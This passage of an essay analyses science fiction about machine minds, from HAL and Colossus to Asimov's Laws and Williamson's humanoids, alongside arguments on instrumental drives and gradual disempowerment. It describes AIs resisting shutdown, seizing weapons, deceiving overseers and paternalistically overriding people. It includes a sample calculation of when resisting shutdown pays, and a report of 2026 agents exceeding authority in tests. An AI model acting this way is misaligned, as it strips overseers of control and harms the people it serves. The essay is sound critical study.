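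Capek might not have minded the distinction. After a public discussion in London, he protested that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to a guide to the play, also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

### Hatred, and orders that conflict

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the military computers of America, Russia and China become conscious and merge into a single mind called AM. It kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. AM hates its makers because they gave it a mind but no way to use it except in war.

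AM goes to great trouble to keep the last five people alive because it needs someone to hate. An indifferent machine would have let them die, or never noticed them. AM has almost unlimited power over their bodies, but Ellison shows little of its thinking, and it isn't hard to surprise. The narrator, Ted, realises that death is the only escape, and he and another prisoner kill the others with spears of ice before AM can intervene, and it can't bring the dead back.

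HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001* (1968), bears no one ill will. He reports a fault in equipment that turns out to be working, and the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting him. He kills one of them and the three in hibernation. Stanley Kubrick's film, whose scientific advisers included Good, leaves his reasons obscure, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains them. Mission controllers had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts, although his makers had designed him to give accurate information. The strain causes him to make mistakes, the astronauts begin to distrust him, and he kills because he thinks they will disconnect him.

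If Clarke is right, the controllers could have prevented the killings by letting HAL tell the truth. That makes HAL's case the most hopeful of the four, although nobody on the ship knew enough to find the fault in time. HAL calculates faster than people and can read lips, but he is not obviously wiser than the crew. In the film, he locks David Bowman out of the ship and apparently thinks Bowman cannot get back in without his helmet, but Bowman does so through an emergency airlock.

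The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, on the film of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), contrasts the film's computer with the "neurotic" HAL. Colossus is calmer than HAL and much more intelligent than the people who made it.

### How people lose control of Colossus

Charles Forbin has spent twelve years building Colossus, a computer that will control the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America. In the novel's opening chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, he tells the President that it is ready, then tries to warn him. He recalls an insecticide that let red mites thrive by killing the bugs that ate them. People could withdraw the insecticide, but with Colossus, Forbin says, "there is no way of walking back". The President, thinking mainly of the relief of no longer being responsible for millions of lives, orders Forbin to switch it on.

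If a President can turn off a deterrent, an enemy might frighten or trick him into doing so. But making it impossible to stop also prevents him from turning it off when he has a good reason to. The builders also let Colossus do the last safety check itself, over three days and nights, because it can do this better than they can, and they accept its verdict.

People then lose what control they have left:

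1. The President announces that a machine is now responsible for the nation's defence. Once it is running, according to a line that Kirkus Reviews quotes, "no human being can touch Colossus".
2. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a direct line to it. Nobody expected it to ask for anything, but Forbin thinks the request fits its mission, and both governments agree.
3. The two computers begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for anyone to monitor.
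4. The governments fear for their military secrets and cut the line. Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian fires one at Texas. They refuse to intercept the missiles until the line is working again. The leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands.
5. Forbin and his Soviet colleague plan to disable the warheads a few at a time, during routine maintenance. The computers watch Forbin through cameras and microphones, and have the colleague killed.
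6. Colossus declares that it rules the world and orders Forbin to build a still more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight.
7. Colossus notices the sabotage, explodes a tampered warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile.

After the first of these events, the line to Guardian is almost the only thing people can still switch off. They try it once and suffer the consequences. Colossus never has to escape or seize a weapon, because it already has all the weapons. Each of its requests and threats extends a power that people deliberately gave it. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, relates that Colossus tells Forbin he will come "to respect and love me", and Forbin answers "Never!"

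Critics differ on what Colossus wants. The encyclopedia's entry on the film says that the computer "develops ambitions of its own". Cynthia C. Scott, writing in *Strange Horizons*, thinks it seeks absolute power because it can't guarantee peace without controlling humanity, the source of war. Her reading explains most of the plot. A computer whose task is to prevent war has reason to care about saboteurs, the other side's missiles, and its own survival, but it has no reason to avoid killing thousands of people unless its makers told it to.

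But her reading doesn't explain everything Colossus does. Preventing war doesn't obviously require Forbin's love, and by the end Colossus is also debating plans to improve mankind. In the second novel it runs cruel experiments on human emotion, including one to see whether an artist will die to save the *Mona Lisa*, which he does. It is probably simpler to say that Jones gave his machine some ambition too. One could argue instead that a ruler keeps the peace better if it understands and pleases its subjects, but then almost any conduct would count as defence.

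### Asimov's Three Laws

By the time he wrote his own robot stories, Isaac Asimov had tired of the plot in which a scientist builds a robot that destroys him. He named the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's novel, in which Victor Frankenstein refuses to make his creature a mate because he dreads "a race of devils". Asimov objected that engineers make dangerous things safer, by putting hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, and he saw no reason why they wouldn't do something similar for robots. Jones gives Forbin the opposite view. When a colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, Forbin replies that it should be compulsory for everyone else, as Dellinger recounts.

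Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (*Astounding*, 1942). He credited them to his editor, John W. Campbell, who said he had only picked them out of Asimov's stories.

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

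In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Hours later they find him circling the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

Gases near the pool could destroy Speedy, so the Third Law pushes him away. The Second Law pulls him forward, but only weakly, because Donovan gave the order casually. Speedy's makers had also strengthened his Third Law, since he was expensive. Because the danger grows as he gets closer, he advances when he is far from the pool, retreats when he is near it, and ends up at the distance where the two laws balance.

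To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose the order pulls Speedy in with a strength of 4, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 20 divided by his distance from it in hundreds of metres. The two balance at 500 metres, since 20 ÷ 5 = 4. The engineers try to drive Speedy home by throwing acid that gives off more of the dangerous gas. If that raises the 20 to 30, the balance moves out to 750 metres and Speedy runs in a bigger circle, which is roughly what happens in the story. Powell finally walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law is far stronger than the other two.

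As the Laws are worded, the Third gives way whenever it conflicts with the Second, so Speedy should have walked straight into the gas and been ruined. Asimov's engineers wrote a strict ranking but built a robot that weighs one law against another. The two designs usually lead to the same behaviour, and the engineers discover the difference when their lives are in danger.

### Why the Laws make good plots

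A robot that obeyed sensible rules without trouble would give a writer little plot. In his stories about the Three Laws of Robotics, Asimov usually showed a robot that seemed to have broken a Law, then had a character work out that it had been following the Laws all along. He later wrote, with some relief, that he could always find another story in their sixty-one words. People sometimes cite the Laws as a ready-made solution, which is odd because the stories that made them famous are mostly about how they go wrong.

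In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the trouble begins when the makers weaken the First Law. Robots at a research station keep dragging scientists away from brief, harmless doses of radiation, so the company builds some robots that must not injure people but may let them come to harm. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, sees the flaw. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight over a man without breaking the Law, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch the weight before it hurt him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, which the altered Law would allow.

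Calvin also says a robot might want to do this because robots are superior to people and would resent taking orders from inferiors if the First Law didn't hold them back. Capek's Radius said much the same. Asimov complained about the Frankenstein plot, but in this story at least he kept the resentful robot and used the First Law to restrain it.

### What the Laws leave out

Machine ethicists, who study how machines could act ethically, have criticized the Laws for several reasons, including that they don't define their terms. In "Liar!" (1941), a telepathic robot counts hurt feelings as harm and so tells everyone what they want to hear, which hurts them more when they find out. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots consider which human beings most deserve obedience and conclude that they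 themselves are the best qualified.

Even if their terms were perfectly defined, the Laws would often conflict with themselves. A robot surgeon would have to injure a patient to help him. A robot that can save only one of two drowning people must let the other come to harm, and the First Law doesn't specify which. The clause forbidding inaction is also extremely demanding, because somebody is always in danger somewhere, and a robot that took the clause literally would never have time to obey an order.

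The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued in 2008 that the Laws are a poor basis for machine ethics whatever the moral status of robots, drawing on Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). In that story, two bullies threaten to take a thoughtful robot apart, and he couldn't resist if they ordered him firmly enough to submit. In *R.U.R.*, Domin offers to have his secretary, Sulla, cut open to prove that she is a robot. Helena asks Sulla whether she would allow it, and Sulla says yes. If such robots have minds that matter, the Three Laws are a slave code, and the robots that obey them are its victims.

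The biggest practical gap is that Asimov never explains how to get a rule into a machine. The Laws are built into the mathematics of his robots' "positronic" brains, and readers have to accept that the engineers managed it. That omission is arguably fair in fiction. An engineer today can write "do not harm people" in a system's instructions, or train the system on examples of harmless behaviour. Either may make harm less likely, but neither guarantees that the system will follow the rule in a situation its makers didn't foresee. Robin Murphy and David Woods offered alternative laws in 2009, and their first one applies to people rather than robots. Under it, nobody should deploy a robot unless the whole arrangement of people and machines meets the highest safety and ethical standards. Forbin could have cited that rule to the President, though it wouldn't have fixed Speedy's malfunction.

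### Reasons that come with almost any goal

Yudkowsky's argument that a machine could destroy people out of indifference has a more general form. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), argued that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final one. These include gaining resources, staying switched on, becoming more intelligent and keeping the final goal unchanged. A capable system that can foresee their usefulness has a reason to pursue them all, unless something in its final goal counts against doing so.

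Suppose a computer tasked with preventing war estimates a 95% chance of peace if it stays on and an 80% chance if people switch it off. By its estimate, staying on raises the chance of peace by 15 percentage points. If resisting shutdown would add 5 points to the risk of war, the computer still does better by resisting. If resisting would add 20, it should let people switch it off. This calculation doesn't depend on fear of death, so the machine doesn't need a Third Law to make it protect itself.

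This argument explains most of what the computer does in *Colossus*. It defends its link to Guardian, punishes sabotage and orders a more powerful machine, all of which would help it prevent war. The argument also explains HAL's murders, since he can't complete the mission if the crew disconnect him, but not his original mistake. It doesn't depend on emotions like AM's hatred or Radius's pride. Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) had already expressed the idea in a few lines. Engineers link all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now. A man jumps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The story makes sense even though Brown never states the machine's goal.

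The main objection is that the argument assumes a machine that pursues some result in the world and will consider any means of achieving it. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun wrote in 2019 that animals want to survive because evolution made them that way, and that an intelligent machine needn't share the urge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard reply is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He is right that even a modest goal gives some reason to stay switched on. But a robot that has to bring one cup of coffee in the next five minutes has almost nothing to gain by guarding against shutdown, and if its makers also taught it to stop when told, it may not consider resisting at all.

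How great the danger is depends on how open-ended the goal is and what the machine will do to achieve it. Preventing war everywhere and for ever is about as open-ended as a goal can be, and Jones's President gave the machine that goal along with the missiles. The argument is weaker as a prediction about AI in general, because it doesn't show that developers will build systems with such goals or that training will produce them by accident.

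In 2026, AI agents from more than one company exceeded their authority, in the worst cases by breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. METR reported in August that the agents in one such attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, a motive much closer to Colossus's than to AM's.

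## Helpful machines and the fear of dependence

Colossus kills people who interfere with it, but some writers worried instead about machines that nobody would want to stop. These machines do what they were built to do, and people welcome their help and eventually can't manage without it. Samuel Butler had already argued in 1863 that machines would never have to rebel, because people would come to depend on them in this way.

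### A machine that nobody understands

*The Machine Stops*, by the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909), is the classic story about dependence on helpful machines. Nearly everyone on Earth lives underground, each in a small hexagonal room. Buttons bring food, music and hot baths, and a glowing plate shows the faces of friends on the other side of the world. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music from her armchair, knows several thousand people but can't bear to be touched. Her son Kuno wants to meet her in person and to see the surface, where the air is supposedly deadly.

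People first adapt to the Machine in small ways. Vashti would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size everywhere, and a different size would mean altering the whole system. The authorities also make people fit the system, killing any baby who promises to be strong because an athlete would be unhappy in the Machine's rooms. Later the Central Committee abolishes the respirators that people need for going outside. Hardly anyone objects, and even the lecturers on the sea find they can assemble a good lecture from earlier ones. By then people are praying to the Machine's instruction book, although they avoid the word "religion".

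Meanwhile, people lose their understanding of the machinery. The designers left full directions, but each of their successors learns only part of them, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When gasping noises spoil the music, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to see to it. The noises continue, and she comes to hear them as part of the tune. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater, but they protest when the beds stop arriving, because they can't do without sleep. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Then the communications fail, followed by the light and the air. Vashti and Kuno die in the ruins, but Kuno has seen people living on the surface, and he believes they will carry on.

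The damage occurs because people get used to each defect and stop making the complaints that might have led to a repair. This doesn't require a superhuman mind, since the Machine never outthinks anyone and may not think at all.

The weak point in Forster's story is that divided knowledge doesn't usually have this effect. Probably nobody understands every part of an airliner, but specialists can consult one another and test whether a repair has worked. Forster partly answers this objection, because his characters have also stopped testing things. A celebrated lecturer tells them to beware of first-hand ideas and to get theirs tenth-hand if possible. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics ignored the story for much of the twentieth century or treated it as a youthful folly.

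### Machines that never break down

Forster's civilisation dies because its machinery fails, but in *Twilight*, John W. Campbell (1934) imagined one that dies although its machinery works perfectly. Ares Sen Kenlin, a time traveller from the year 3059, describes the Earth of seven million years later. He walks into a city that people left at least 150,000 years before, where repair machines still go about the streets and a restaurant serves him a good meal. The machines carry on because nobody has ordered them to stop, and the people who remain in other cities have forgotten how to give the order.

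These people have better brains than ours. One of them does difficult integrals in his head to help Kenlin get home, but only because Kenlin asks. They have almost lost their curiosity, and though they wonder about the stars and the machines, they do nothing about it. They are also dying out. In a city of 100,000, one child is born each month, and the longest-lived people reach 3,000 years. Even if everybody lived that long, twelve births a year would sustain only 36,000 people.

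Campbell asserts that people living among the machines lost their curiosity, but he doesn't really show why, since plenty of people who have never gone hungry become scientists. He also blames loneliness. Humanity had wiped out diseases and insects, then the animals that ate its crops, and finally all the life in the sea, which left it with no other creature for company and no possible successor. Kenlin restarts five ancient thinking machines and orders them to build "a curious machine". As in "The Last Evolution", Campbell has machines inherit what people have lost, though Kenlin could have asked them to restore people's curiosity instead.

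In "The Machine" (1935), Campbell's machine notices the problem for itself. The blogger mporcius (2021) recounts the plot:

1. An alien people build the Machine and tell it to make life better. It runs everything for them, and over many generations they grow ignorant and worship it.
2. It decides that it isn't improving their lives after all, and leaves so that they will have to look after themselves.
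3. It reaches Earth in the 1950s and takes over the work here too. By the early twenty-second century, most people do nothing but lounge about and play games.
4. It announces that it is leaving again. The food dispensers and air cars stop, and many people turn to cannibalism.
5. A minority survive in an abandoned northern city. They include Tal Mason, who has built an old-fashioned aeroplane as a hobby, and others who know how to grow food or repair old equipment.

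The Machine justifies the deaths by the survival of the race. It doesn't ask anyone whether they agree, and according to mporcius it doesn't try anything gentler, such as withdrawing over fifty years while teaching people to farm. It had also forbidden people to fly aeroplanes like Mason's because they were dangerous, which discouraged the people its plan depended on.

The cure doesn't last, either. After a few generations the settlers' descendants drift south, where food grows on the trees, and lose the habit of work. They begin to worship the memory of the Machine as "Gaht". If wild fruit has the same effect as the Machine, Campbell's main complaint is about ease, and machinery is only one source of it. His two sequels support this reading. In them, alien invaders enslave the idle humans and breed them for work and intelligence, which Campbell presents, at least at first, as a benefit.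 The cleverest humans eventually drive the invaders out.

mporcius cites the editor Lester del Rey, who thought that "The Machine" surprised readers because they all longed for machines to make life easy. That may be true of people who read *Astounding*, but Forster had made the case against such machines twenty-six years earlier.

### A machine that helps anyone do anything

Murray Leinster took a more cheerful view in *A Logic Named Joe* (1946). The story describes household machines called "logics", which have screens and keyboards and draw on a shared store of information. People use them for telephone calls, news and accounts. One logic, Joe, has a tiny manufacturing fault that makes him want to be as useful as possible.

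Joe disables the filters on the shared store, and logics everywhere start offering to tell people how to do whatever they want. They tell drunks how to sober up, advise small children about sex, and explain to would-be murderers how to avoid detection. A dangerous former girlfriend uses the service to track down the narrator, a married repairman called Ducky.

Joe bears no malice and gives each person what they ask for. He would pass any test of obedience that involved one user at a time. But a request can affect someone else, and when a man asks how to poison his wife, Joe never considers her interests. The filters had crudely protected people in her position, but one faulty machine could remove them for everyone because all the logics shared the same data store.

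Ducky wants to shut the whole system down, but a technician refuses because business and government depend on it and nobody remembers how to do without it. Forster's people took many generations to become this dependent, whereas Leinster's seem to have taken only a few years. Ducky finds Joe in a family's home and unplugs him, which works only because the fault is in one machine. An article from the Computer History Museum discusses the story among science fiction's "lucky guesses" and describes it as more farsighted than most.

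### An order to guard people from harm

Unlike Joe, who refuses nothing, the machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) end up refusing almost everything. They are small, graceful black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

The humanoids arrive as a business. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town and can barely pay his bills. On his way home one afternoon, he finds a humanoid showroom where an empty lot had been. A humanoid greets him by name, offers a free trial with no money down, and tells him it is time to discuss closing his own firm. Its brochure shows a woman bent over a typewriter, then the same woman on a beach while a humanoid types. Underhill has to admit the brochure is better than anything his own company has.

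Underhill's business fails, and the town accepts the humanoids. They take over the cooking and the driving because stoves and cars are dangerous. They rebuild the Underhills' house with doors that only a humanoid can open. Underhill's daughter Gay, who was going to be a great musician, gives up because the humanoids play better than she ever will. When people are still unhappy, the humanoids operate on their brains.

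The Underhills' lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. After his discoveries led to a devastating war on his home planet, he built machines that would protect people from one another. He feared that somebody would use them as weapons, so he made their orders impossible for anyone to alter, including himself. With Underhill's help he tries to destroy the central brain that controls them, and fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that his memories of inventing them were a delusion. Underhill, who had enjoyed mending a screen door with his own hammer on the night he met Sledge, now has nothing to do but sit with his hands folded, and he assures the humanoids that he is happy.

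Guarding people may mean disobeying them, and the motto's wording doesn't settle which comes first. The humanoids always put guarding first, and their rule doesn't weigh a danger against any benefit. Someone who enjoys swimming may accept a one-in-a-million chance of drowning, but a machine that counts only harm will forbid the swim because the risk isn't zero. It will forbid many safer activities for the same reason. These restrictions make people miserable, which the humanoids also count as harm, so they change the people, still without breaking their orders.

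Williamson said in a later interview that much of the story's feeling probably came from his childhood on an isolated farm, where adults protected him from every possible danger and he couldn't hate them because he loved them. This may be why Underhill has no villain to fight.

### The same rule as good fortune

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1950), four great computers called the Machines manage the economy of a world without war or unemployment. Earlier computers helped to design them, over so many generations that no human can check the Machines' work. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about small failures, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal in Mexico falling behind schedule. He suspects the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, of ignoring their advice in order to discredit them.

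Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, tells Byerley that the Machines already know about the disobedience and allow for it when they give advice. They obey a version of the First Law of Robotics that protects humanity as a whole, and since humanity would suffer without them, they must protect themselves too. They therefore arrange for their opponents to lose influence, doing as little damage as possible, and keep quiet about it because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because there need never be another war.

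| | "With Folded Hands" | "The Evitable Conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Any danger or unhappiness that affects any person | War, want and other damage to humanity as a whole, including the loss of the Machines |
| What people know | Everyone can see that the humanoids are in charge | Calvin and Byerley work it out, and most people have no idea |
| Whether people can refuse | At first, but later they can't open their own doors, and surgery removes the wish to refuse | Anyone may ignore the Machines' advice, but the Machines correct for it |

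How the machines define harm affects daily life more than whether they rule in secret. The Machines don't stop anyone from swimming. If they announced tomorrow that they ruled the world, people would be upset but could keep their jobs and hobbies. Gay would have lost her music even if the humanoids had worked in secret.

Underhill can see what has gone wrong, though he can't fix it. In Asimov's world, nobody would find out if the Machines were mistaken about what was good for humanity, and anyone who began to suspect it might lose his position. Calvin can't check either. She trusts the Machines because of the First Law, even though she has seen it misfire.

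Refusal achieves nothing in either story once the machines are established. Asimov's people can refuse advice, but like Underhill they can't change their rulers' aims. Calvin answers that humanity never controlled its future, which always depended on economic forces it didn't understand. She has a point, but economic forces don't identify critics and make them harmless, as the machines do. People also sometimes learned to manage those forces, for instance by insuring bank deposits to stop bank runs.

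### Losing control with nobody in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument about real AI that has much in common with these stories. In its account, economies, governments and cultures have served people as well as they have partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work and the fighting, a government can neglect its citizens and suffer little for it. The paper compares this with states that live on oil money and have less need to keep the public happy.

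This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, much as the humanoids undercut Underhill. The losses also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power have less political influence to protect what they have left. The paper concludes that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

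The argument shares Forster's idea of a gradual surrender in which each step is convenient, and Leinster's point that a society may depend on a system too heavily to switch it off. It doesn't require people to become lazy or stupid, as they do in Campbell's fiction. They could stay as curious and skilled as ever and still lose their influence because AI did the same work for less. It also doesn't involve a single machine following a single order that someone could reword.

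Forster's Vashti gets her hot bath, and the humanoids would never let anyone starve, because the machines in both stories still exist to look after people. The biggest change in the account by Kulveit and colleagues is that this care may end. They describe institutions that may have no such purpose once they stop needing people, so people who are no longer useful could also lose their living. Kuno had already seen this possibility. He tells Vashti, his mother, that the Machine needs people only to keep it going, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

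Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he doubted the scenario would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what they intend. People with trustworthy AI advisers could ask them where things were heading and how to protect themselves. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power.

A credible warning would have helped Vashti, who had only Kuno to warn her and thought he was mad. It would have done less for Underhill, who understood the threat to his business within minutes and couldn't stop it. For someone in his position, a warning helps only if enough people can act on it together, perhaps by taxing AI companies and giving everyone a share of the money. Norway is some evidence that they could. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the income into a public fund and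 stayed democratic. But Norwegians had built their democratic institutions while their government still depended on their work and taxes. If the same holds for AI, people would need to secure their share before employers and governments stop needing them.

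## Stories that hope for superhuman minds

Forster's Machine and Williamson's humanoids look after people without making them wiser. Other writers hoped that a greater mind might live in peace and understand the universe, which they thought human minds were too small, or too separate from one another, to do. In most of these stories, people grow into the greater mind or become part of it, often giving up a great deal.

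### A mind made of other minds

*Star Maker* (Stapledon, 1937) begins with an unhappy man sitting at night on a hill above his suburban house. He thinks of his marriage as a single life larger than his own or his wife's, but wonders whether it can matter in such a large universe. The rest of the book applies this idea of a shared life on a much larger scale. The man's mind leaves his body, travels among the stars and joins with the minds it meets. Telepathy unites the inhabitants of a world into a world mind, then the worlds and stars of a galaxy into a galactic mind. Eventually, a little more than half of all the galaxies form the mind of the cosmos.

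Stapledon's Great Brains got stuck because their makers had given them intellect and little else. The cosmic mind avoids this problem because it includes every kind of creature that supports it. Its members go on living their own lives, with work, friendships and quarrels, and their differences make the whole more intelligent. Much of this depends on telepathy. Before the planets and the stars can communicate, they fight a terrible war. The planets have been steering stars for their own purposes without realising that stars are alive, and the stars explode to destroy them. The two sides make peace only after each discovers that the other has a mind.

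The galactic mind looks back contentedly on the suffering of everyone who lived before it and calls their pain "the little price to be paid for my future coming". It believes that its existence compensates them, because it is what they had been longing for. But a mother who wanted her sick child to live did not want a galaxy to become enlightened instead. The mind judges her suffering to be small after benefiting from it, and she can't be asked whether the exchange was fair.

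Stapledon then puts the cosmic mind in a similar position when it meets the Star Maker, who created the cosmos, and expects to be loved. The Star Maker looks at it as an artist looks at a finished work, sees its flaws and already wants to make something else. The cosmic mind protests that it is nobler than its creator because it can love. Then it feels ashamed and decides that having existed is enough. Readers who distrusted Fido's devotion to Odd John may distrust this surrender too. Afterwards the stars run out of energy and the cosmic mind dies with them.

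### Asimov's question and Brown's answer

In "The Last Question" (1956), Isaac Asimov imagines a machine that can do something about the end of the universe. He wrote it in a single sitting and called it his favourite of his stories, according to Boing Boing's *Asimov's favorite story*. The story begins in 2061, when two slightly drunk technicians bet five dollars on whether anyone could ever reverse entropy, the gradual spreading of energy until none of it is usable. They ask the computer Multivac, which replies that it has insufficient data. Over the next ten trillion years, people ask Multivac's successors the same question and get the same reply.

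Meanwhile the computers provide almost everything else, including solar power, travel between the stars and immortality. One character complains that the Galactic AC has undone all its other solutions by preventing death, because the population now doubles every ten years. He expects people to fill the known universe in ten thousand years, but that estimate is far too long. Starting from one full galaxy, they would fill more than a hundred billion galaxies after 37 doublings, or 370 years.

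In Asimov's *The Last Question*, human minds eventually leave their bodies in storage and merge with the computer one by one, each losing its identity in a way that is "somehow not a loss but a gain". Asimov doesn't explain how this could be a gain, and these people, unlike the members of Stapledon's cosmic mind, don't seem to keep lives of their own. Asimov was less confident in "Eyes Do More Than See" (1965). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence* entry describes its characters as immortal beings of energy who mourn the bodies they have given up.

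In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", a computer finally works out how to reverse entropy after the universe has ended. Nobody is left to tell, so it demonstrates the answer by saying "Let there be light!"

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) has nearly the same premise as Asimov's story. In both, people ask an enormous computer an ultimate question, and it answers by taking the place of God. Brown's computer declares itself God and kills the man who reaches for the switch. In an afterword printed with "Answer", the editor Jim Baen recalls that he first took it for the same story as Asimov's, then decided that it wasn't anything like the same story and "just happened to have the same plot".

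Brown's story is the frightening one, even though only one man dies in it and Asimov's ends with no people at all. Asimov's ending feels hopeful because the computer is still working on a question that people asked it, long after anyone could make it do so. Brown's computer gives its answer and immediately defends itself against the people who built it, while trillions of others watch and will have to live with what it does next.

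The people in Asimov's story have no more control than the people in Brown's. Multivac already corrects itself in 2061 because no human could correct it fast enough, and its distant successors stay where nobody can find them. But nobody tries to switch any of these machines off, so the reader never learns how they would respond.

### Everyone becomes more intelligent at once

Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) imagines people becoming far more intelligent while remaining separate individuals. In the novel, the Earth has been passing through a force field that inhibits the brain for a hundred million years (Zacharias, 2019, *Brain Wave by Poul Anderson*), and it leaves the field as the story opens. Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (35)*, estimates that every person and animal becomes five times as intelligent. A rabbit in a trap works out how to open it. Nobody chose the change or can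 decline it. Johnson, in *Think fast*, contrasts the force field with the scientists who cause the change in "Flowers for Algernon".

An IQ test that compares people with one another could not detect the change if everyone became more intelligent together. The scale sets the average at 100, so the average would still be 100 afterward, and someone could improve enormously and still rank last.

Archie Brock, a farmhand with an intellectual disability, becomes cleverer than most people used to be, but everyone around him has become cleverer still. When the other workers leave, he runs the farm with his dog and some escaped circus animals. He is often lonely, but he can read and plan for himself, and he has useful work to do.

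Sheila Corinth, a physicist's wife, had been content with an ordinary life. Now she can't stop thinking about death and the emptiness of the universe, and she eventually gives her own brain electric shocks to make herself less intelligent. Greater understanding helps Brock because he had suffered from not understanding things, but Sheila's happiness had depended partly on not thinking about certain things. Being clever already doesn't protect people either. Glenn remarks that the smart people become "super-geniuses" and go mad.

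Society gets worse before it gets better. People quit jobs that now bore them, including the jobs that keep cities fed. Animals let themselves out of their pens. There are riots, a violent new cult and a revolt against the Soviet government. Anderson makes people smarter but leaves their desires much the same, so they become better at getting what they already wanted, which for some included hurting each other.

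Order does return, and people develop a compressed language and build a ship that can reach the stars. Then a group of conspirators tries to put a machine into orbit that would recreate the field and make everyone stupid again, but others stop them. The conspirators could fairly say that nobody had agreed to become more intelligent. But they decided for the whole planet without consulting Brock, who hadn't agreed to lose what he had gained.

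At the end, the most intelligent people leave for the stars, where they plan to help younger species without being noticed. Brock, others like him and the animals keep the Earth. This solution is much kinder than Odd John's, since here the superior people move out. It also avoids the question of whether people of such unequal abilities could share a planet. Science Fiction Ruminations' *book review brain wave poul anderson 1954* (2013) calls the ending "somewhat frustrating" and the social commentary "dubious", and suggests that an editor made heavy cuts.

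### Rescue or abduction

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called the Overlords arrive over the world's cities and end war and poverty. They stay out of sight for decades because they look like devils. People grow comfortable and rather listless, and some start an artists' colony, New Athens, hoping to recover their ambition. Then a child in the colony begins to dream of other planets, and the change spreads to other children. They develop immense mental powers, stop being individuals and join the Overmind, a bodiless being that the Overlords serve. Adults can't follow them. The people of New Athens kill themselves, and the children destroy the Earth as they leave.

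The Encyclopedia.com article *Childhood's End* says that the Overlords are preparing the children to "transcend into a superhuman entity". *Clarke, Arthur C. 1917–*, on the same site, says that the aliens destroy the planet "before abducting all of the world's children". The second article is wrong about who destroys the planet, but either could pass as a fair description of what a parent on Earth would see.

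A reader who thinks that something human survives in the Overmind will prefer the first description. Huntington (1974), in *The Unity of Childhood's End*, reads the end of the Earth as both a tragedy and "a continuation of the human spirit". He admits that Clarke combines two conflicting ideas: the Overmind is as far above the Overlords as they are above us, yet it also fulfils something that was in us from the start. Clarke says little about what the children keep of their humanity, but they seem to take no interest in their parents or in anything their parents cared about. The machine F-2 in "The Last Evolution" had no human ancestors, but it promised to carry on in humanity's name, and in that respect it is closer to us than these children.

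The children's parents never agreed to the transformation, and the Overlords made sure that they couldn't. Samuelson (1973) describes the deceptions in *Childhood's End*. The Overlords first claim that they have come to stop humanity from destroying itself, and only later reveal that the Overmind sent them to oversee the children's change. They had also stopped human research into psychic powers. Even if the transformed children approved, that wouldn't settle whether the change was right, because the transformation might have produced their approval, much as Sledge was cheerful after the humanoids operated on him.

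Clarke's title, *Childhood's End*, suggests a reply. Nobody asks small children whether they want to become adults, and few adults would choose to go back. But parents know what adulthood is like and can usually still talk to their children once they have grown up, whereas nobody on Earth knows what the Overmind is like. Even the Overlords, who have watched other species join it, have only a theory that it is trying to grow and "to extend its powers and its awareness of the universe", which could also describe an empire.

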